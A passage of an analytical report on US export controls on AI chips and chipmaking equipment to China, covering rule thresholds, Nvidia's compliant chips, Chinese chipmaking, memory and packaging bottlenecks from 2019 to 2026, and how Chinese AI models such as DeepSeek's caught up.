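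Huawei, a much larger company, was harder to stop. After it went on the Entity List in May 2019, it could no longer freely buy American parts, but TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed. In 2020 Washington blocked this with a "foreign direct product rule", which applies American law to certain foreign goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories used many American machines, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September. By then, Huawei had had sixteen months to stockpile chips.

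The United States depended on the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered one from ASML in 2018. EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export it. The Dutch government had granted one but, under American pressure, let it lapse in 2019, and ASML never delivered the machine. The United States added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020.

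The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the controls from listed companies to all of China. It argues that a list was not enough because officials often could not tell which companies belonged on it. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China was removing barriers between civilian and military industry, which made it harder for suppliers to know who would finally use a product. The rule therefore required a licence for any controlled chip going to China, and the bureau would normally refuse it.

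### The official aim

The bureau gave military reasons for the 2022 rule, noting that supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions and help design hypersonic missiles. It also noted that AI can speed up military planning and logistics, guide autonomous weapons and help the state watch its citizens. By 2023 the bureau was putting more weight on large AI models themselves, which it thought could help design weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks.

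In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now wanted "as large a lead as possible". By that standard, the controls succeed if they leave Chinese AI companies with less compute, whether or not China later builds any particular weapon.

One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that China's military relied mainly on older, Chinese-made chips, which the controls would hardly affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. This answer is only partly convincing, since China had already built the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer with its own processors. The controls have a better chance of restricting commercial AI companies,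 which need far more chips. The controls' military value therefore depends partly on how much the Chinese armed forces come to rely on those companies' models.

### The performance threshold

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two criteria. One was computing performance, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Chips can typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length puts the two on the same scale. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992.

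The other test was whether the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100's links run at exactly that speed, so the bureau probably set both limits with the A100 in mind.

Nvidia responded by slowing the links between its chips. It sold China the A800, a version of the A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, and then in 2023 the H800. The H800 matched the newer H100 in the arithmetic used to train AI, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

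Slower links reduce performance somewhat because a large model is spread across many chips that have to keep exchanging results. If an H100 spends 10 per cent of its time exchanging data and the rest calculating, an H800 takes 12.5 per cent longer to do the same work, because its exchanges take 2.25 times as long. If the exchanges take 30 per cent of the H100's time, the H800 takes 37.5 per cent longer. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. The H800 was still far better than having no H100-class chip, and the bureau later acknowledged that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI nearly as well as the controlled ones.

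In October 2023 the bureau removed the link test. One of its replies to commenters says that it kept the test, but the new control text has none. It also renamed the arithmetic score "total processing performance" and defined it more exactly:

Total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. The A100 performs 156 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is still 4,992.

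The bureau then added a test of "performance density", which is the score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's silicon made with advanced transistors. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Chips below those limits fell into a less restricted category if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China after giving the bureau 25 days' notice, unless the bureau objected.

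The density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones. If an H100 were cut into eight equal chips, each would score about 1,980, well below 4,800. But area and performance would fall in proportion, so each chip would keep the H100's density of 19 and still need a licence. Cut into ten, each chip would score less than 1,600 and escape the rule, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

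| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Performance density | Covered by the 2022 rule | Covered by the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score under the rule is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. Its performance density is also low because it is as large as an H100 but has much of its arithmetic capacity disabled.

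The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance, so it is much worse for training. But its memory is about a fifth faster than the standard H100's. A model generating text has to keep reading its parameters from memory, and memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The H20 is therefore quite good at running trained models, an ability the score does not measure.

Gaming cards needed separate treatment because some are powerful enough for AI work. The 2023 rule exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

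In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to fall just under the limit but still allow AI work, she would restrict the chip the next day. Yet Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025. A precise threshold avoids restricting ordinary trade, but it also lets companies design chips that fall just below it.

Measuring the controls' effect from October 2022 is misleading, because for most of 2023 Chinese companies could still legally buy H800s, which had nearly all the training ability of the best American chips. The sharper cut in legal supply came in autumn 2023.

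The bureau also tried to limit diversion with the 2023 rule. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, though it would generally approve sales there unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. It asked cloud companies for their views on the renting of compute, which it did not yet restrict.

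### Denying tools

Blocking a sale of AI chips to a Chinese company reduces the compute it has that year. Blocking a sale of chipmaking machines has no immediate effect, because the factory can keep running the machines it already owns, but it reduces what the factory can make in later years. Suppose a set of machines would let a factory produce 100,000 AI chips a year from the second year onwards. Without them, China would have 400,000 fewer chips by the end of the fifth year, unless the factory found a substitute. Blocking a single sale of 100,000 finished chips would reduce China's supply by only that number.

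Tool controls also counter a side effect of the chip controls, which is that Chinese chipmakers gain customers at home when Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. Britain's ban on exporting machines may have sheltered Belgian machine-makers in a similar way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the 2022 rule covered tools because domestic production was another way for China to obtain advanced chips. The bureau had also stopped Chinese designers from having controlled chips made abroad. Alibaba and Biren, two Chinese companies whose AI chips TSMC manufactured, reportedly reduced their chips' processing speed to stay within the limits.

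Controls on chipmaking tools can create the same problem earlier in the supply chain, by giving Chinese toolmakers customers. A commenter on the 2022 rule complained that it had already significantly helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that Chinese firms might fill gaps in the market and promised to adjust the controls.

The 2022 rule required a licence for almost any American item going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. The bureau normally refused these licences but considered applications from American- and allied-owned factories in China case by case. The tool controls took effect on the day the bureau announced them. It later said that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines first.

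Chinese buyers still had some time to stockpile equipment, because ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell them many of their machines. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on export controls in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September. Deep-ultraviolet machines use longer wavelengths than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but can still make quite advanced chips if the factory prints a layer in several passes. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders for less advanced factories, so stockpiling may explain only part of it.

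In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended American controls to more chipmaking tools, including some ASML models that the Dutch did not yet control. The Dutch government took over licensing of those models in September 2024.

### The December 2024 rules

The new rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, according to law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. They added 140 organisations to the Entity List and placed controls on 24 more types of chipmaking tool and three types of software (Morgan Lewis, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

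They also extended American law to many more foreign-made tools. Modern chipmaking machines contain chips, and nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the bureau told exporters to presume that a listed type of foreign tool fell under American law if it contained even one chip. It exempted most exports from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. Other governments could get their exporters exempted for some of the tools by adopting equivalent controls. Under CoCom, by contrast, Washington had needed its allies' consent to add to the common list.

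The most important new item was high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. If the memory is too slow, the processor is idle much of the time. Chinese AI chips depended on imported stacks, so restricting them could slow China's chip production even if its factories made good processors. The rule covered any stack that could move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20.

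The bureau also changed its definition of an advanced memory chip. The old definition was based on the spacing of the circuits, but factories could fit in much more memory by stacking layers without reducing the spacing. The new one is based on the size of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

Chinese chipmakers could also order equipment for a factory making older chips and use it in an advanced one nearby. The bureau told exporters to treat a factory making older chips as suspect if it was physically connected to a building that made advanced chips. Exporters also had to investigate new customers that shared senior managers or technical leaders with a company on the Entity List.

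### Limits on engineers' work

Chipmaking machines need regular adjustment, spare parts and software updates, and customers often depend on the manufacturer's engineers. The 2022 rule restricted this help as well. It required "US persons" (American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States) to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Support included servicing a machine or arranging its delivery, even if the machine was not subject to American export law. Earlier limits had generally applied only to people who knew their work would contribute to a prohibited use, such as a nuclear or missile programme. The new limits took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after the tool controls, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

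American toolmakers withdrew staff from some Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the main part of this rule to add only five licence applications a year. People probably had little reason to apply when refusal was so likely.

This part of the American policy is the most like Britain's ban on recruiting artisans, because both tried to control know-how by restricting the people who had it. But the American rule applies directly to workers, wherever they live, and they have more to lose by breaking it. An American engineer in Shanghai who may want to go home cannot ignore the rule as easily as a cutler who had reached Boston in 1817 could ignore British law.

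The rule still left ways for know-how to reach China. It did not cover engineers from Taiwan, South Korea or Japan unless they had American citizenship or residence. In October 2023 the bureau exempted Americans who worked for companies based in allied countries, leaving those governments to decide what their firms could do. The 2022 licence requirements for chips and tools did not apply to deemed exports, so they did not stop a Chinese engineer at an American company from learning about the technology there and later taking that experience home.

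The withdrawal of American engineers resembles Moscow's recall of its experts in 1960, but the Chinese were much better prepared this time. Their chipmakers already had many modern machines and experienced staff, some of whom had worked at leading foreign firms. By Cohen and Levinthal's argument, they should have been able to solve more problems alone. In 2023 SMIC was already making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones without EUV machines.

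## Chinese chipmaking under the controls, 2019–2026

AI chips are harder to make than the phone processors SMIC was producing in 2023. They are several times larger, they need stacks of fast memory beside them, and few developers will use them without good software. Huawei, which accounted for about half of Chinese companies' domestic AI chip sales in 2025, long met some of these needs with foreign parts, but its stockpile is running out.

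### Designing for weaker factories

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The 950 joins two pieces of silicon, known as dies, of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous chip, the 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but SMIC has to make most of the 950's, and Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them because too many large dies from SMIC would be defective.

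Huawei also split the 950 into two versions. The 950PR has slower, more plentiful memory and suits the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip reads the whole prompt at once and arithmetic speed is the main limit. The 950DT has the scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and suits the second stage, when the chip writes the answer and memory speed matters more.

Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, the gap per dollar falls to about 3.4 times, and the two chips have roughly equal memory speed per dollar. So a Chinese company running existing models may not be at a large disadvantage, if it can get the chips.

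### Repeated patterning at SMIC

Lithography machines print lines on a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and lines too close together blur into one. SMIC's best are immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In a single exposure they can print features small enough for roughly the 28-nanometre generation.

To make finer patterns, the factory prints every second line and etches it into the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern slightly and prints the lines in between. By repeating this on the most detailed layers, SMIC can reach 7 nanometres and a little beyond.

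Every extra pass takes machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. Each pass must also line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, or lines will touch or break. If each extra pass ruined 1 per cent of the dies, about 74 per cent (0.99³⁰) would survive thirty extra passes. An EUV machine avoids much of this loss because one exposure can replace several.

Large dies make the problem worse. If faults fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of faults per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of Huawei's small phone processors come out well, which implies a D of about 0.0026. The same fault rate gives these yields for larger dies:

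| Die | Area, square millimetres | Share without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each die | About 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each die | About 665 | 18% |
| A die near the maximum size | 800 | 12% |

Designers can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip, so real yields may be higher than this. SMIC does not publish its yields. Outside estimates for Huawei's AI chips in 2025 ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

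CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese manufacturing of processors three to five years behind TSMC. The lag looks longer when measured by transistor density. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's density is close to the figure IFP gives for TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, which went into production in 2018.

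SMIC can partly offset its low yield by processing more wafers, if someone pays for them. It aims to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026 news broke that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies the company as Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from China's leading lithography firms. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC and two other chipmakers. ASML's shares fell by more than 8 per cent on the day the news broke.

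This was much sooner than some forecasters expected. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had put commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s, as *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out. But five machines are not commercial scale, and ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026. The Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Some critical parts come from Japan, according to the Ukrainian report *Конкурент ASML* (bin.ua), so allied governments could still delay production. ASML sold its first immersion machine in 2003, and its customers did not make 7-nanometre chips in volume until 2018. The Chinese engineers should need less time, since they know what works and SMIC has years of experience with ASML's machines.

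A Chinese EUV machine is further off. A team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which relays a Korea Herald article. The government wants chips from it in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Some Korean specialists doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

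In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, displayed an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares it with ASML's demonstration equipment of 2007, which produced about 10 watts, and its early production machines of 2012, which produced up to 11. The comparison is probably generous, because Langdao seems to measure the light at its origin, before mirrors collect it. Nobody outside the company saw the source switched on. A factory also needs extremely precise mirrors and a machine that runs reliably for months.

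### Memory

Memory limits China's output of AI chips more than processors do, at least for now. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) contains eight or more memory chips, connected by thousands of tiny vertical metal links. A fault in any layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers has an 85 per cent chance of being good, only 27 per cent of the stacks work (0.85⁸). At 95 per cent a layer, 66 per cent work. A memory maker that is slightly less reliable at each layer therefore produces far fewer working stacks.

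Only 25 to 30 per cent of the eight-layer HBM3 stacks made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, were good before final testing, and about 70 per cent of those passed the final tests, which leaves 18 to 21 per cent usable. These figures come from *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian article that relays the Korean newspaper Chosun. Chosun's sources are unnamed and are in South Korea, where CXMT's two strongest rivals are based. However, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives a similar yield of 20 to 30 per cent for the next generation, HBM3E, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader.

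In October 2026 CXMT nevertheless planned to start limited production of HBM3E within two months. Chinese AI chipmakers were so short of memory that they would buy CXMT's even if it cost more than the foreign equivalent. Huawei and three other companies had already raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent.

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest supplier of ordinary memory, but it has done much less well with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It struggles mainly with connecting and stacking the chips, which takes practice as well as equipment.

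Epoch's median estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 rule or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

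About a third of the 1.5 million chips therefore use foreign memory. Epoch estimated the smuggled amount from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative. The total is more certain, since Huawei reportedly expected to ship that many.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Memory would be less of a bottleneck by then. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's chips to pull further ahead of Huawei's over the same period.

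### Packaging

Chinese companies have assembled and packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Huawei is relying on that experience. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei planned a system of 8,192 for the end of 2026. The larger system cannot connect every chip to every other at full speed, so engineers have to divide the work so that chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours. Nvidia's best Blackwell servers do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as CloudMatrix, according to IFP. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is probably less of a problem there than it would be in most countries.

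Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of SMIC's transistors could match the density of a finer process that SMIC lacks the machines to run. Huawei started with phone chips in 2026 and reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and 41 per cent lower power use. Its AI chips are not due to use the technique until 2030, because they are bigger and much hotter. If 12 per cent of near-maximum-size dies are good, about 1 in 70 randomly matched pairs will have two good dies.

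Epoch thinks Huawei chose this route partly because export controls cover few of the machines that bond layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one such machine, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Like British machine tools in the 1840s, this equipment is legal to export and helps the buyer get round a ban on something else.

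### Software and the failed DeepSeek run

The most demanding AI companies have used Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years and reported its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Epoch reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

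It is hard to tell from one failure whether the chips, the connections between them or the software contributed most. Training severely tests all three, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. Running a finished model is easier. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that by November 2026 widely used open-source software could run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems.

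CANN may improve faster now that Chinese AI companies have fewer alternatives and more reason to report its faults, though most of them still prefer Nvidia for training.

### Estimates of total output

In October 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, estimated Huawei's expected production in 2026 at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents and that of American companies, which mostly have their chips made in Taiwan, at 6.89 million. IFP converted different chips into B300-equivalents by their processing performance. One B300 is worth about 3.8 H100s on this measure.

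The Huawei range combines two conflicting forecasts. The low figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half from 2025 because of manufacturing bottlenecks. The high figure comes from Bloomberg, which expected output to rise by about two-thirds.

To estimate American output in 2026, IFP first used Nvidia's revenue to estimate that the company made 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025, which brought the total in existence to 3.34 million. IFP assumed that this stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to 7.68 million, so Nvidia would have to produce 4.34 million. Nvidia was using 63 per cent of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that nearly all American AI chips need, and dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 gives an American total of 6.89 million. The growth rate is the weakest assumption, but even if American output were only half as large, Huawei's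 would be less than 5 per cent of it.

Epoch later estimated Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia alone. IFP's upper figure works out at about 610,000, so Huawei seems to have done better than either forecaster expected, perhaps because the 950PR avoids the HBM shortage. Huawei's output is still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Some of this output relies on foreign-made parts. Up to October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. Huawei had obtained more than two million of the TSMC dies through a front company. That route is now closed and the stockpiles are nearly gone, so Huawei's output in 2027 should show much more clearly what Chinese factories can do.

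### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that American controls had pushed China's semiconductor effort "into high gear" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). He accepts that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run.

The best evidence for this is what Chinese buyers did once they lost a foreign supplier. TSMC made Huawei's chips until 2020, and SMIC would probably not have gained such a demanding customer if that had continued. SMIC did not entirely welcome Huawei's business, and came under pressure to push its foreign machines to their limits to make Huawei's designs, according to American Affairs. Buyers would not pay extra for CXMT's HBM if they could freely buy SK Hynix's. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025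 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Engineers have also moved, including the former ASML staff in Shenzhen.

In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) took the opposite view, telling a Senate committee that China was already determined to become self-reliant, so selling it more would only help it get there. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, but is struggling to reach the frontier in chips, where the controls are tight.

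The dates support Feith's account of China's intent. In 2014 China set up its first national chip fund and planned to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. That year its banking regulator also told banks to make 75 per cent of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019, though it suspended the rule after foreign companies complained. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts state support at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. Some of that money came after the controls began, including a third national fund of $47.5 billion in 2024.

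But a government can want self-sufficiency while its companies keep buying the better foreign product. The state could subsidise a Chinese lithography machine in 2014, but it could not easily make SMIC rely on one while ASML's were for sale, and the controls gave SMIC its own reason to try using one. Feith's other industries are also imperfect comparisons, since Chinese firms in several of them could learn from foreign partners and buy foreign equipment. That suggests China can catch up without controls, and perhaps faster, but solar panels are much easier to make than EUV machines.

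Chan and Feith are partly describing different effects. Controls can give Chinese toolmakers customers years earlier while leaving Chinese chipmakers with worse tools. For AI companies, the second effect has clearly been larger so far. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group finds that the controls still hold China's total computing power well below America's, and expects the long-run outcome to depend on whether China can build its own supply chain.

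The best-known economic study, a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, examines the effects on American suppliers. They matched these suppliers to Chinese customers that the US government had placed under export controls. After a customer came under controls, its suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers in general, including some that the controls did not cover. The suppliers did not replace them with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent on average relative to what market movements would predict, a combined loss of some $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell too.

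This supports one part of Chan's argument, because Chinese companies not under controls also lost American suppliers and had to look elsewhere. It doesn't show whether they found good replacements in China. The losses could also leave American firms with less money for research, which would shrink the lead that the controls are meant to protect. That risk seems smaller during the AI boom. ASML, for instance, plans to expand its capacity for immersion machines by 30 per cent in 2027 even though China's share of its business has fallen.

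### What a fair comparison needs

Any estimate of the controls' effect depends on what one assumes would have happened without them. China would still have had its 2014 plan, and the AI boom would still have raised demand for chips. Huawei would probably still be using TSMC, and would have better chips and less interest in SMIC. The comparison also has to start before April 2018, when Washington stopped supplies to ZTE and gave Chinese companies reason to prepare for further cut-offs. A trend drawn from 2018 to 2022 already includes some of the reaction to controls.

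Market share is a poor measure of progress because it also rises when foreign sales fall. Chinese companies had 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas before 2023 Nvidia alone had 90 per cent or more. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market in 2026. But if Chinese firms sold 100 chips and foreign firms 900, a fall in foreign sales to 144 would raise the Chinese share from 10 to 41 per cent with no increase in Chinese sales. Chinese output did grow, but better measures of progress are how much computing power it adds and how far Chinese chips lag behind Nvidia's.

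A researcher could compare products that lost their foreign suppliers, such as EUV machines, with products that kept them, such as the machines that bond layers of chips. But Washington deliberately restricted the products that China found hardest to make, so slow progress on them doesn't by itself show that the controls worked. A fairer test is whether progress on each product sped up or slowed down after the restriction. Even then, Chinese engineers who move to a restricted product leave other work behind, so faster progress on that product may slow progress elsewhere.

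CXMT's case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the controls. Foreign memory makers shifted capacity to HBM for AI servers, which made ordinary memory scarce and expensive and helped CXMT gain market share (BOFIT, *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race*, 2026). That would probably have happened without the controls, and the extra revenue can help CXMT pay for its own work on HBM. CXMT was developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and the United States did not restrict HBM sales to China until December of that year. CXMT may therefore have started the work before the restriction, although it already had good reason to expect one.

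## How Chinese AI models followed American ones, 2023–2026

In November 2023 a model from 01.AI, an eight-month-old Chinese start-up, reached the top of a ranking of open AI systems. Part of its technology came from LLaMA, a model from the American company Meta. According to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, industry insiders thought China was then at least a year behind the United States in generative AI, and one investor put the gap at two to three years. Most estimates from 2026 put it at three to seven months, even though Huawei's output of AI chips was worth less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Chinese companies made up part of the chip shortfall with rented and smuggled foreign chips. They also learned a great deal from American models and found ways to train their own with less compute.

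### Ways to catch up

A company trying to match a rival's model can read published research, build on models others have released, hire people who know the work, train more efficiently, or train on the rival's outputs.

01.AI built on LLaMA, an open-weight model whose trained parameters people could download and run themselves. A company can continue training such a model on new data, or borrow only its design. 01.AI's founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said the company had trained its own model from scratch. If so, LLaMA saved 01.AI design work, but the company still had to pay for training.

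Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help others do it too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Similarly, in September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Several other companies had reasoning models within months.

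Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders copy too. DeepSeek published a more efficient training method called GRPO, which OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said had greatly sped up research at most American labs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). Hiring probably favours the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Followers also have to run experiments to find out what works, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) use much more compute for these than for their final training runs.

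### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It averaged 94.1 on four tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. In an earlier round of the same comparison, Meta's Llama 2 had scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7.

V3 became famous for its low training cost. In its technical report, DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of owning the chips.

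The compute figure itself is plausible. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, and uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it made by training V3 further. This extra stage cost less than $300,000, according to Hugging Face, not counting the cost of V3 itself. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

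Several methods kept the cost down. Using only some of the parameters for each token saves arithmetic. Multi-head latent attention saves memory by compressing the data a model stores about the text so far. GRPO made reinforcement learning cheaper, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Older methods trained a second model to estimate how promising each attempt was. GRPO instead compares a group of attempts at the same question with each other.

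DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The models are therefore better evidence of how much the 2022 rule allowed than proof that the chip controls had failed, as many people took them to be.

### Open models and efficiency research after the controls

DeepSeek let anyone download V3 and R1, and other Chinese companies followed. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, thinks the chip shortage probably encouraged both the efficient methods and the sharing.

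Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this in data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted "forks", copies users make of a project, in the weeks around four American policy events, three of them export control rules. After these events, projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 weekly forks from users they classed as Chinese and 0.012 from those classed as American. They also found that from 2022, the number of Chinese papers on compressing models, running them efficiently and training them with less memory grew relative to American papers.

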